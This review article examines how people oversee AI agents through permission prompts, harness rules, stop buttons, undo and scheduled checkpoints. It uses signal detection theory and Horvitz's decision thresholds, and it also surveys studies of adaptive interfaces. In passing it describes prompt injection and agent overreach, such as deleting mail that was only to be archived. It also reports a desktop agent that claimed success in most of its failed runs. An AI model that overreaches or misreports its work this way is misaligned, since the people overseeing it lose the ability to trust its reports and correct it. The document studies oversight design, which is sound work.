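# What research on delegation and predictable interfaces says about overseeing AI agents

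## How a person oversees an AI agent, and how to tell whether the oversight works

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by calling tools over many steps. It can run commands, edit files, send messages or fill in web forms, often while the person who started it is doing something else. Human oversight is what that person does to keep the agent's mistakes from causing harm. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening in it, and they judge it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise calls oversight effective only if it has a tangible effect on outcomes.

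Users oversee an agent through an interface, which may offer a permission prompt (a request to allow or deny an action before it runs), a plan to approve, a page of rules, a record of the work, a stop button or an undo command. Researchers in human-computer interaction and human factors have studied such arrangements since the 1980s, and experiments with language-model agents followed in 2025 and 2026. The practical question is which interface choices help people catch an agent's mistakes and which lead them to approve without checking.

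### One agent, one inbox

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to archive the newsletters in their inbox, then email their colleague Dana a summary of what needs an answer this week. A language model only writes text, so a surrounding program, called the harness, has to operate the mailbox. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools (search, read, archive, delete, send). The model replies with a tool call, which is a structured request for an action, such as a search for messages with an unsubscribe link. The harness runs the search and sends back the results, and the cycle repeats, usually until the model replies without a tool call. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) treats the model in this cycle as untrusted: "its reply is a request, not a decision." Code or a person can refuse the request before the harness carries it out.

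A user may have many reasons to refuse an agent's action. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's work into perception, decision and execution, and an agent archiving newsletters can make a mistake at each stage. It may misread an invoice as a newsletter. It may choose a quicker method than the user had in mind, such as archiving everything older than a month. Or new mail may arrive between the search and the archiving, so that a command meant for forty newsletters also archives a letter from the bank. Strangers can also send emails containing instructions aimed at the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. The agent may also overreach, which means doing something the task didn't authorise, such as deleting emails the user asked it to archive.

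### Where the user can come in

A person can oversee some of an agent's actions in advance by setting standing rules that allow, ask about or forbid a class of actions. For example, the rules might allow the agent to read mail, require it to ask before sending any, and forbid it to delete any. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) has the harness check prohibitions first, then permissions, and pass any remaining actions to a person. Which list an action belongs on depends on how reversible it is and how much damage it could do. Categories that are too broad hold up harmless actions, while overly narrow ones make the rules tedious to maintain.

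Oversight also depends on how a rule is enforced. A ban on deleting that the harness enforces makes the delete call fail, but an instruction from the user to "never delete anything" works only as long as the model complies. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, consider such an instruction no better than a promise to behave. They reviewed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 16 had configurable limits on what the agent can reach, 15 had approval of individual actions during the work, and 14 had user-written rules or instructions.

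The user can also ask for a plan that specifies which senders count as newsletters, what the summary will cover, and which address it will go to. Corrections are easy at this stage. But unless someone has built a check, nothing in the cycle described above ensures that the later tool calls follow the plan.

Suppose that, while the agent is running, the harness pauses a call to send a message and asks the user for permission. Gaube and colleagues list what must then go right. The relevant information must be available, which it isn't if the prompt names the tool but omits the recipient. The user must notice the information and interpret it correctly, for instance by remembering that the address book contains two Danas. The user also needs the authority and skill to intervene, and an intervention must be feasible at that moment.

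The user can also follow the trace, the record of the agent's steps and stated reasons, and interrupt the agent. Even a stop button takes some engineering. Under one of Joshi's rules, no new tool call or model request may start after the user presses Stop. Joshi's own harness passed the tests of that core rule but failed another part of the checklist item on stopping.

Some products now replace the person with an automated reviewer, a model that allows, blocks or escalates the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced such a reviewer as the default for most subscribers to the company's coding agent. Safe actions go ahead without a prompt, and the user is asked about only some of the actions the reviewer blocks.

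After the agent finishes, a person can review its work and, where undo exists, reverse it. The agent's closing message is a poor basis for review. In *CURA* (2026), one desktop agent claimed the task was complete at the end of 64 of its 71 failed runs and declared a failure in none of them. To find out what happened to the inbox, a user has to open the archive folder and look. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers and found that they did oversight work before, during and after the agent's run, but rarely watched an agent live.

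### Four properties that designers can change

*Predictability* is how well a user can say in advance what a system will do. A predictable system can still make mistakes. For example, a filter that archives every message containing the word "unsubscribe" will archive some important mail, but its user can foresee this and write an exception. An agent that judges each message on its content may make fewer errors, but the user will find it harder to predict which messages it will get wrong. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent sometimes follows instructions and "sometimes it tries to go on a tangent."

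*Reversibility* is whether the state before an action can be restored, by whom, and how easily. The user can move an archived message back in a second. A deleted message may be recoverable until the trash empties, and after that perhaps only by the mail provider. The summary sent to Dana can't be unsent. These three calls look similar in a trace, but the case for prompting the user beforehand is much stronger for some than for others.

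*Granularity of delegation* is the size of the unit a person hands over or approves. With forty newsletters, the harness could show forty prompts, one for the batch, or none beyond the original request. Small units are easy to judge one at a time, but there are many of them. Wang and colleagues note that a single request to restructure a program's login code can set off dozens of prompts. Large units hide more detail. Chen and colleagues point out that one shell command may do the work of many clicks, which makes it easier to log but widens the consequences of a mistake. They add that small actions can also be dangerous, since a single click can confirm a destructive operation.

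*Mixed initiative* means that the person and the system can each start, interrupt or hand over work. The agent might pause to ask whether the bank's monthly notice counts as a newsletter, or the user might interrupt to say that anything from the school stays where it is. A permission prompt is a very limited form of this, because the system decides when to ask and the user can answer only yes or no. Handing work back to the agent can also go badly. A developer in the interviews found that a redirected agent did not get back on track, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

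These properties can partly substitute for one another. If archiving is easy to undo, the user has less need to foresee every message the agent will archive, and can reasonably approve the whole batch at once. The email to Dana is hard to undo, so the user needs to know its contents beforehand and approve it separately.

### Catch rate and false refusal rate

Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a choice between assessing oversight with checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and with empirical tests, which take a lot of resources. A checklist can establish that a product has a permission prompt, but finding out whether people use the prompt to stop anything requires a test. The test needs actions for which someone has decided beforehand whether they should be stopped.

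Two rates describe an overseer's performance. The *catch rate* is the share of harmful or unauthorised actions that the overseer blocks, and the *false refusal rate* is the share of acceptable actions they block. Neither is enough on its own, because an overseer can get a perfect catch rate by blocking everything, which stops the agent from doing any work, or a false refusal rate of zero by allowing everything.

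Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, turns the pair into a description of the person. It assumes that each action gives the overseer some amount of evidence that something is wrong, and that the overseer refuses when the evidence passes a threshold. *Sensitivity* is how well the overseer tells harmful actions from acceptable ones. The *criterion* is how much evidence the overseer wants before refusing. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed this as a framework for studying human oversight, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies it to language models that review recommendations. With $H$ for the catch rate and $F$ for the false refusal rate, the usual formulas, as given in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), are

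$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

Here $d'$ is sensitivity and $c$ the criterion. The function $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve: $z(0.5)$ is 0, $z(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and $z(0.01)$ about −2.33. A $d'$ of zero means that the overseer cannot tell the two kinds of action apart, and a positive $c$ means reluctance to refuse. (The formulas assume that the evidence is equally spread out for harmful and acceptable actions.)

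If a bright red border around every prompt raises both the catch rate and the false refusal rate, it may only have made people more inclined to refuse, which is a shift of criterion. Showing the recipient's full address could instead help them see which emails are wrong, which would be a gain in sensitivity.

The number of approvals doesn't show whether a reviewer is catching harmful prompts. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 prompts are harmful. A careful reviewer blocks 90% of the harmful prompts and 1% of the safe ones, about 28 in total. A careless reviewer who blocks 28 prompts at random approves about as many, but catches fewer than one harmful prompt on average.

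| Illustrative figures | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts blocked, of 20 | 18 | 0.6 |
| Safe prompts blocked, of 980 | 9.8 | 27.4 |
| All refusals | 27.8 | 28 |
| Approval rate | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Sensitivity $d'$ | 3.6 | 0 |
| Criterion $c$ | 0.5 | 1.9 |

The two reviewers have the same approval rate, but the careful one lets 2 harmful actions through and the careless one about 19. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many click through by reflex. They may well do so, but careful reviewers could produce the same figure. Rubber-stamping means approving without a check that could have led to refusal, and an approval rate doesn't show whether a check took place.

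The approval rate becomes informative once someone knows how many of the actions were harmful, but in ordinary use nobody knows that. If 100 of 1,000 actions were harmful, a person who approved 97% of the 1,000 rejected only 30, so they must have approved at least 70 harmful ones, however carefully they read.

### Why the setting of a study matters

The same person can score differently in different studies, partly because errors are more common in some than in others. In the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 7 of the 18 actions were overreach. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, each session contained one dangerous command, in some cases after fifty or more other prompts. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search,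 the kind of task that baggage screeners and radiologists do. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations in the criterion), but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Targets typically appear in half the trials of a laboratory task, but in well below 1% of real baggage checks and cancer screenings.

If that carries over to permission prompts, a study with many harmful actions will overstate how often people catch them in daily life. It is hard to say by how much, because reading a prompt is not visual search, and the smaller studies in the pool found larger shifts, so the average may be too high. The shift was also larger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right, and users of agents often don't get that feedback. Rarity also raises the share of refusals that are mistakes, even when the reviewer is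 just as skilled. With 2 harmful prompts in 1,000 instead of 20, the careful reviewer in the table would block 1.8 harmful actions and about 10 safe ones, so roughly 85% of the refusals would be mistakes.

People also take more care when they have something of their own at stake. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007), 67 bank customers did routine online banking, and at one point a full-page security warning replaced the password page. Among participants playing a fictional account holder, 22 of 35 went on to enter the password, compared with 8 of 22 among those using their own accounts. The groups were small, but the difference was statistically significant across all the warning signs in the study (p = 0.037). Anthropic's testers worked in a specially built environment with no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful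 than they would be with their own projects.

What participants know about the test can also affect their performance. In *Phishing for the Truth*, 117 people managed 50 emails in a role play, and the experimenters told only half of them that the study was about phishing. Those who knew took longer and were better at telling fake emails from real ones (higher sensitivity), but they were no more inclined to call an email fake (unchanged criterion). A vaguer hint may do little. Schechter and colleagues told some role players that their character cared about password security, and they behaved no more safely than the others. Anthropic's testers fall somewhere in between, because they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. That might have raised their catch rate while the lack of stakes lowered it, and the study cannot separate the two effects.

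Evidence from outside the laboratory has different gaps. Usage data come from people whose own files are at risk, and errors occur at their natural rate, but researchers can't compute a catch rate unless the actions are labeled as correct or mistaken. Interviews can explain why someone stopped reading prompts, but they are a weak guide to how many people did. A technical test of an undo function shows whether it restores files, regardless of whether anyone is watching the agent. An incident report establishes that a failure can happen, but it usually doesn't record how often people caught the same mistake before the action ran.

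## Theory of when a machine should act, ask or wait

A permission prompt takes a little of the user's time on every action and helps only when the agent was about to do something wrong. If the agent never asks, its mistakes go through, but if it asks about everything, the user might as well do the work. Researchers debated when a machine should ask well before language models could use tools. Some of them modeled the trade-off mathematically, which is useful partly because they had to state their assumptions about the user.

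### The debate between Shneiderman and Maes

In early 1997, Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, and Pattie Maes, head of a software agents group at the MIT Media Lab, held two public debates on whether people should operate software themselves or delegate work to it. Excerpts appeared as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997).

Shneiderman coined the term *direct manipulation* in 1982 for interfaces in which the user takes quick, small, reversible actions on visible objects and sees the effect at once. His showpiece was FilmFinder, which plotted about 1,500 films as colored points by year and popularity. The user moved sliders to narrow the set, and the titles appeared once fewer than 25 films were left. The program did not try to predict what the user might like. Shneiderman wanted interfaces to be comprehensible, predictable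 and controllable, mostly because he thought people could then take responsibility for what they did with them.

Shneiderman also argued that people notice patterns nobody thought to program a machine to look for. When his group plotted 4,700 juvenile justice cases, they saw odd yellow lines and suspected a bug. The lines turned out to be groups of young people brought in on the same day on the same narcotics charge. He doubted that anyone could build an agent to anticipate such patterns. His argument about responsibility has held up better than this one, which is weak now that a language model can find patterns no programmer specified.

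Maes defined a software agent as a program that knows its user's habits and interests, takes initiative, keeps running while the user does something else, and adapts as the user changes. Her case for agents began with users' growing workload. In the 1970s files stayed where their owners put them, but the web changed constantly and could not all be shown on a screen. Users also had less training than before and more to keep track of. Lecture notes from Brandeis University's *Agents* quote her 1994 objection that direct manipulation makes the user start every task and watch every event. She said that an overloaded person eventually has to delegate. She also pointed out that people don't want to do some jobs themselves, and gave the example that she would not repair her own car even if the engine had a perfect interface.

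One of her group's systems, Kasbah, looks a lot like a present-day agent with a standing rule. A user could tell it to sell a U2 album within two months, ask $12 at first, go no lower than $9, and hold out until near the deadline. The agent then haggled with other people or their agents. The user set the lowest price and left the individual offers to the agent.

Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the title of their debate suggests. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation rather than replace it, that they need a good interface underneath, and that users must be able to bypass them. She accepted that delegating means giving up some control over details. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", that software may adapt out of sight as long as what the user sees stays predictable. For example, saving a file involves many hidden decisions about where to put the data on the disk,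 but the user only needs to know that the file is saved and will open again. By this standard, an agent can hide the order in which it searches a mailbox, but it must show the user whom it chooses to email.

A member of the audience asked about cockpits and medical systems. Maes replied that she had deliberately worked on problems where errors do little harm, such as recommending the wrong web page, because agents that always do the right thing would be very hard to make. Her argument therefore doesn't cover agents that delete files or send messages. Shneiderman answered that operators who can't predict an automatic system tend to switch it off in an emergency, even when it could have helped.

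Shneiderman later added a story about his camera, whose autofocus Maes had suggested was a kind of agent. A colleague used it to photograph their debate, and almost all the pictures came out blurred. The camera worked well enough for someone who could predict its behavior, but the photographer didn't know that it focused on a narrow area in the center of the frame. Shneiderman took part of the blame for not explaining this and thought that the photographer and perhaps the manufacturer might share it.

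Neither debater offered data on whether people who supervise an agent catch its mistakes. Shneiderman ended by pleading for studies of real users doing real tasks, and complained that the organizers of an agents conference had refused to include supervision as a topic. Maes thought the real challenge was to design an interface that let users understand an agent and control it when they wanted to. Later experiments on adaptive toolbars complicated Shneiderman's emphasis on predictability. *Decision-Theoretic User Interface Generation* (Gajos, Weld and Wobbrock, 2008) suggested that a large gain in accuracy may be worth some loss of predictability.

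Shneiderman and Maes have both kept their main positions. In *Human Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2021) still held that people must be able to anticipate what automation will do because they are responsible for it. He also wanted human control to grow along with automation. Interviewed by Rogers in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, Maes remained optimistic about agents but complained that engineers neglect the human side of the design and that users trust AI tools when they shouldn't. The debate left open how to decide whether an agent should take a particular action.

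### A threshold for acting

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz proposed a way to decide whether a program should act, ask or wait. Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, had built LookOut, an add-on to the company's Outlook mail program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save.

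Help that nobody wants has a cost. The usual cautionary tale is Microsoft's Clippy, which *Why Johnny Can’t Use Agents* (2025) lists among the overzealous designs that frustrated users. Horvitz therefore compared four outcomes: the system acts or waits, and the user either wants the action or doesn't. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. Only two differences between these numbers matter for the choice. Let $G$ be the gain from a wanted action and $B$ the loss from an unwanted one, each compared with waiting:

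$$G = u(\text{act, wanted}) - u(\text{wait, wanted})$$

$$B = u(\text{wait, unwanted}) - u(\text{act, unwanted})$$

If $p$ is the probability that the user wants the action, then acting is worth $pG - (1-p)B$ more than waiting, on average. This is positive when

$$p > \frac{B}{B+G}$$

Horvitz plotted the expected utilities of acting and waiting as two straight lines and used $p^*$ for the probability at which they cross. Solving for $p^*$ gives the formula.

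Suppose the agent from the inbox example is about to send the summary to an address it believes is Dana's. A correct email saves the user one minute ($G = 1$), and a wrong one costs four minutes of apologies and repair ($B = 4$). These figures are invented, and a misdirected email can cost far more. With them the threshold is 4/5, so the agent should send the email without asking only if it is more than 80% sure. (Only the ratio of $B$ to $G$ matters here, so the unit could just as well be money.)

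The threshold depends on the user's situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone deep in another task, which raises $B$ and therefore the threshold. A larger screen lowers $B$ because the window covers less of it. When a user wants help and is in a hurry, waiting does more harm, which raises $G$ and lowers the threshold. LookOut let users set the utilities or set the thresholds directly.

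Designers can also change the action itself. One of the paper's twelve principles is that a system should do less, but do it correctly, when it is unsure. When LookOut couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it showed the user the whole week. An email agent can similarly leave the summary in the drafts folder. The user gains a bit less because they still have to press Send, but a draft addressed to the wrong Dana does almost no harm.

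The theory's weak point is estimating $p$. LookOut only had to judge whether a message was about scheduling, and Horvitz trained its classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant. The system then kept learning from the user's actions. An agent with a mailbox, a browser and a command line has to make a different judgment at almost every step, usually without a thousand similar cases to learn from. It may also have to estimate whether the user wants a particular version of the action, such as an email with this recipient and this wording.

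### Adding the option of asking

Horvitz treated asking the user as a third option, alongside acting and waiting, with its own utilities. Asking is usually worse than acting if the user wants the action, because it takes time, and better if they don't. This produces two thresholds for $p$, the probability that the user wants the action. The system waits when $p$ is low, asks in the middle range and acts when $p$ is high. Some interface agents of the 1990s already had two such thresholds, which users adjusted themselves.

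In the simplest case, asking reduces the user's payoff by a fixed amount, $c$, and the user always answers correctly. After asking, the machine acts only if the user wants the action, so asking is worth $pG - c$ more than waiting. Asking is therefore better than waiting when $p > c/G$. It is better than acting when the expected harm it prevents, $(1-p)B$, is greater than $c$, which means $p < 1 - c/B$.

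If the prompt about Dana takes six seconds, or 0.1 minutes, asking is best for any $p$ from 0.10 to 0.975. At $p = 0.9$, sending the email without asking gains 0.5 minutes on average, while asking gains 0.8 minutes. An agent that overrates its accuracy and estimates $p$ at 0.98 when it is 0.90 will skip the question and lose an average of 18 seconds each time.

Being able to undo an action lowers the upper end of the range in which asking is best, which is why reversible actions can be treated more leniently. Suppose the action is archiving a newsletter, and the user can restore a wrongly archived message in 15 seconds, so that $B = 0.25$. Asking is then best only from 0.10 to 0.60, and above 0.60 the agent should archive and let the user fix any mistakes.

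The reduction in $B$ depends on whether the undo works, which technical tests can check, and on whether the user notices that something is missing. If the user notices half of the wrongly archived messages and loses four minutes to each of the others, the average loss is about 2.1 minutes, and asking is again best up to about 0.95.

### When the user approves wrong actions

The ranges above assume that every answer is right. In one of the approval experiments with agents, participants had a catch rate of only 13.6%. Horvitz's framework can account for wrong answers, because a designer can assign any utilities to asking, but the paper doesn't work through that case. The calculation below is this report's own extension and uses the same invented costs.

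Let $h$ be the user's catch rate for unwanted actions, and assume for now that the user approves every wanted one. The unwanted actions that get through still do their damage, so asking is worth

$$pG - (1-p)(1-h)B - c$$

compared with waiting. Asking is the best option when

$$\frac{(1-h)B + c}{(1-h)B + G} < p < 1 - \frac{c}{hB}$$

With $B = 4$ and $h = 0.136$, the range shrinks to about 0.80–0.82. The table gives some cases in between, with $G = 1$ and $c = 0.1$ throughout.

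| Loss from an unwanted action | Catch rate | Ask when $p$ is between | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 0.10 and 0.975 | wait below, act above |
| 4 | 90% | 0.36 and 0.97 | wait below, act above |
| 4 | 50% | 0.70 and 0.95 | wait below, act above |
| 4 | 13.6% | 0.80 and 0.82 | wait below, act above |
| 0.25 | 100% | 0.10 and 0.60 | wait below, act above |
| 0.25 | 13.6% | never | wait below 0.20, act above |

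As users catch fewer unwanted actions, the range of probabilities in which the agent should ask changes mainly at its lower end, until the catch rate gets very low. If the user catches every unwanted action, the agent can propose something that is only 15% likely to be wanted, because refusing it takes six seconds. If the user blocks only half of them, the agent shouldn't propose anything below 70%, because half of the unwanted proposals would go through. So when people check poorly, the agent should *wait* in many cases where it would otherwise have asked, either leaving the action to the user or looking for more information first.

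Asking also helps less when the checker's catch rate is lower. At $p = 0.8$, where acting and waiting are equally good, asking a perfect checker gains 42 seconds on average, while asking someone with a catch rate of 13.6% gains about half a second.

Real users also refuse some actions they should have allowed. If $f$ is the false refusal rate, then there is some value of $p$ at which asking is the best option only if

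$$h - f > \frac{c\,(B+G)}{BG}$$

The required difference $h - f$ is 0.125 for the email to Dana and 0.5 for the archiving example. For the email, a catch rate of 13.6% is just enough if the user never refuses a good action, but not if the user refuses 2% of good actions. For a user who refuses at random, $h - f$ is zero, so asking is never worthwhile, whatever the stakes. Very high stakes don't make a poor check worthwhile either, because as $B$ grows, the required difference falls only to $c/G$, which is 0.1 here, and the agent has to be nearly certain before it should ask.

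The burden of asking and the catch rate are fixed in this calculation, but in practice they probably depend on how many prompts came before, since people pay less attention to a signal they have seen many times. An agent that asks whenever a single prompt looks worthwhile could therefore make all its later prompts less useful. Horvitz's rule can't account for this because it applies to one decision at a time.

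### Scheduling checks over many steps

An agent's early mistake can spoil every step that follows. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied at which points in a sequence of steps a user should check the work. They began by watching eight people supervise three existing agents on five tasks each, including booking travel, filling a shopping cart and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked checking only at the end, but one of them also said they would rather do the job themselves than check every step.

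Most participants handled errors the same way. They compared the final screenshot with what they had expected (*confirm*). If it looked wrong, they went through the history from the beginning to find the first bad step (*diagnose*) and told the agent how to fix it (*correct*). The agent then repeated the work from that step on (*redo*). The agents' descriptions could mislead participants during diagnosis. In one travel task, the activity list showed a click on July 4, while the screenshot showed July 9 selected.

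The model looks for the checkpoints that minimize the expected time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step $i$, and the next check comes after step $j$. Each step $k$ succeeds with probability $p_k$, and once a step fails, every later state is wrong too. The chance that the work is still correct at the check is

$$q_{ij} = p_{i+1} \times p_{i+2} \times \dots \times p_j$$

and the chance that the first error is at step $m$ is $e_{im} = q_{i,m-1}(1-p_m)$, where $q_{ii} = 1$. In slightly condensed notation, the expected time from step $i$ to the end of the task is

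$$T[i,j] = t^{\,j}_{\text{confirm}} + q_{ij}V_j + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} e_{im}\left(\sum_{k=i+1}^{m} t^{\,k}_{\text{diagnose}} + t^{\,m}_{\text{correct}} + \sum_{k=m}^{j} t^{\,k}_{\text{redo}} + V_{m-1}\right)$$

Here $V_i$ is the smallest value of $T[i,j]$ over all possible next checkpoints $j$, and $V$ is zero once the user has approved the last step. The first term is the time the check takes. The second covers the case where there is no error and the task continues from $j$. The sum covers every place where the first error could be. In each case, the user inspects the steps up to the error and explains the fix, the agent redoes the work, and the schedule resumes from the last good step. A program can solve this backward from the end of the task, where a check always takes place.

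In the paper's five-step example, the steps succeed with probabilities 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, so the agent completes all five without an error about 32% of the time. Each confirmation, inspected step and redone step takes one unit of time. Zhou and colleagues report that the best schedule has checks after steps 2, 3 and 5. Solving the printed equation with the same inputs gives checks only after steps 2 and 5, so the published schedule may depend on some detail of the program that isn't in the equation. Both schedules include a check right after the first two steps, which are the least reliable.

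The model spaces checks further apart when confirming takes longer, or when finding a mistake or redoing the work is quick. It places more checks in stretches where the agent is likely to fail. In a simulated 16-step task, it placed a check after nearly every step when each step succeeded 70% of the time or less. The number of checks fell quickly as the success rate rose above 80%, and at 99% only the final check remained.

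### The experiment with 48 people

To test the schedule, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people from a university community supervise a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played the cooking game Overcooked. The tasks had 8, 12 and 16 steps. Each person did each kind of task twice with an error in the same place, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. They also did one run without an error.

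Intermediate checks cut the average task time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.54%). People spent more time confirming in total, but each confirmation was 38% shorter because they had less history to think about. Diagnosis took 17% less time and redoing work took 22% less. The checks saved about 29% of the time for early errors and 2% for errors in the middle, but made the task 4.5% longer for late errors. Afterward, 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks and 7 preferred a single check at the end.

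The 13.54% saving applies only to runs that contain an error, because the paired comparison excluded error-free runs. At the success rates Zhou and colleagues assumed, roughly a third of runs would have no error, and the additional checks would only lengthen those runs, so the average saving in ordinary use would be smaller. The experiment also had no condition with checks at arbitrary points, so it can't show how much the model's choice of points contributed. The simulations suggest that it contributed little, because random checks in about the right number gave an expected time only slightly worse than the model's schedule did.

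In a survey, most participants agreed that intermediate checks reduced errors (81%) and helped prevent harmful ones (83%). But the measured result is about time, and a user can finish quickly by approving a mistake. Six of seven runs contained an error, so participants had much more reason to look carefully than most users of agents do.

### How far the scheduling model applies

Zhou and colleagues motivate their work with benchmark success rates of 30% to 60% for models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. Those rates are out of date, and today's agents are far more reliable on tasks of that length. Under the paper's model, the single final check that participants disliked could well be the best choice for a short task with a current agent. But errors accumulate on longer tasks. At 99% reliability per step, an agent would complete a 16-step task without an error 85% of the time, and a 200-step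 task only 13% of the time. Zhou and colleagues suggest estimating reliability from records of real use and updating the estimate as the agent succeeds or fails.

The model also assumes that a check always reveals any existing error. In the observations that led to the model, participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Two of these involved hotel bookings where it was debatable what counted as an error, such as a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport. In the other three, participants saw that the Overcooked result was off but couldn't find the first mistake, partly because they expected the agent to correct itself. In this model, a missed error is worse than an unnecessary prompt because a passed check marks all earlier steps as correct. A user who notices a problem later will start searching after the check, even though the mistake came before it.

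Another assumption is that the agent can redo any step and lose only some time. In the experiment, that time was 20 seconds for a shopping step and 10 seconds for a step in the other tasks. The assumption is reasonable for adding an item to a shopping cart, but repeating a step doesn't undo a payment or an email sent to the wrong person. A schedule that minimizes time could leave such an action unchecked until the end, too late to prevent it.

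Participants considered more than time when they said how often they wanted checks. One wanted more frequent checks for something elaborate like planning a trip, and only a final check for groceries. It makes sense to check more often when a task is important, but how hard a task looks to a person is a poor guide to where an agent will fail. Many participants thought the shopping task was trivial, but the agent often got it wrong.

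Zhou and colleagues propose extending the cost function to include money, emotional costs and risk. They also propose studying mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions that apply however accurate the agent seems. A designer could use Horvitz's $B$ to choose those actions. The designer would first mark the steps where a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse, then place a check before each of them and use the time-saving schedule for the rest. These checks would still do little good if the user approves whatever appears.

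## Laboratory experiments on predictability and shared initiative

Toolbars and menus that rearrange themselves were an easy way for researchers to test what Shneiderman and Maes had only debated. Like agents, they act on guesses about what the user wants, but the worst they can do is put an item in the wrong place. In later experiments, researchers studied when a program should interrupt its user, and what people delegate when they could also do the work themselves.

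### A predictable toolbar or an accurate one

For *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (2008), Gajos, Everitt and colleagues showed 23 people pictures of buttons and asked them to find and click each one in a modified version of Microsoft Word. Every button they had to find was inside a pop-up menu, but an extra toolbar at the top right of the screen held copies of eight buttons. Users could save time by clicking the copy if the toolbar had one.

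Accuracy was the percentage of targets that the toolbar contained, either 50% or 70%. The predictable version held the eight most recently used buttons. The unpredictable version changed its contents at random, to represent the worst case of an algorithm nobody can understand. Each participant tried all four combinations of accuracy and predictability, with 60 targets in each. For each factor, the table averages results over the other, and ratings are out of 7.

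| Measure | Random | Predictable | 50% accurate | 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the set (seconds) | 186 | 188 | 197 | 177 |
| Copy clicked when it was there | 79% | 78% | 71% | 86% |
| "In control" | 3.73 | 4.73 | 3.80 | 4.66 |
| "Predictable" | 2.70 | 4.12 | 3.11 | 3.71 |
| "Useful" | 4.07 | 4.25 | 3.55 | 4.77 |
| "Frustrating" | 3.39 | 3.11 | 3.86 | 2.64 |

Predictability raised the feeling of control by a full point, and accuracy raised it almost as much. But only accuracy made people faster and led them to use the toolbar more. The researchers also compared the predictable toolbar at 50% accuracy with the random one at 70%. Participants needed 199 seconds with the predictable toolbar and 176 with the random one, which they also found more useful and less frustrating. This surprised Gajos and colleagues, who had expected predictability to matter more than accuracy for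 satisfaction and use. The comparison involved one fairly large gain in accuracy, so it doesn't show how much predictability would be worth giving up for a smaller one.

Some participants did an extra session with an eye tracker. With the random toolbar, they looked there first and failed to find the target 41% of the time, about what chance would give (40%). With the predictable toolbar, the figure was 34%, which suggests that knowing the rule helped them judge when the toolbar was worth checking. This evidence is thin (22 runs by 16 people). A person supervising an agent similarly has to decide which actions to inspect. Many participants also thought the random toolbar was trying to guess what they needed.

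### Menus that rearrange themselves

Earlier studies had found less favorable results for adaptation. Mitchell and Shneiderman (1989), in *Dynamic versus static menus*, had 63 people do 12 tasks with menus in a fixed order and 12 with menus that kept the most frequently chosen items at the top. People who started with the changing menus were slower on their first set of tasks than those who started with the fixed ones. The type of menu made no difference in the second set, but 81% preferred the fixed order.

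In *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (2004), Findlater and McGrenere added a menu that users could arrange themselves. Each menu had a top section with room for four items. In the static version, these were the four items that the participant would need most often, which the experimenters knew in advance. In the adaptive version, the program kept changing the four items to reflect recent and frequent use. In the adaptable version, the 27 participants picked the items.

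Making 200 selections took about 307 seconds with the static menus, 319 with the adaptable ones and 332 with the adaptive ones. The 22 people who arranged their adaptable menus to suit the task were as fast as with the static menus. These times exclude the arranging, which people did during a break and which took an average of 142 seconds across the whole group. Four of the other five had used the adaptable version first, before seeing how much a well-chosen top section helped. Standing rules for an agent may have the same problem, since a user has to write them before seeing any benefit.

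To explain why adaptation slowed people down in these studies but not in the toolbar experiment, Findlater and Gajos (2009), in *Design Space and Evaluation Challenges of Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces*, point to how often the layout changes and whether the user can ignore the change. The menus of 1989 and 2004 moved items, sometimes after every selection, so people couldn't learn where things were. The toolbar only added copies of buttons and left the originals in place. Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues, in *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (2006), had found that 26 users of office software preferred a toolbar of copies to no adaptation. Participants didn't rate a version that moved the buttons themselves significantly better than no adaptation, although it could in theory have saved more effort than the copies.

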